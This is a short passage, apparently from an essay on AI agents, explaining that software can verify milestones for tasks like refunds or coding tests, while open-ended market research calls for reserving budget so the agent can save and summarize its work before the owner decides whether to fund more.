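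This only works when a task has milestones that software can check. The shop can confirm that an order exists and that a refund has gone out, and a coding agent's host can run tests. Market research has no such milestones, so the host could reserve enough of the budget for the agent to save its work and briefly summarize its findings, then pause the agent and let the owner decide whether to pay for more.
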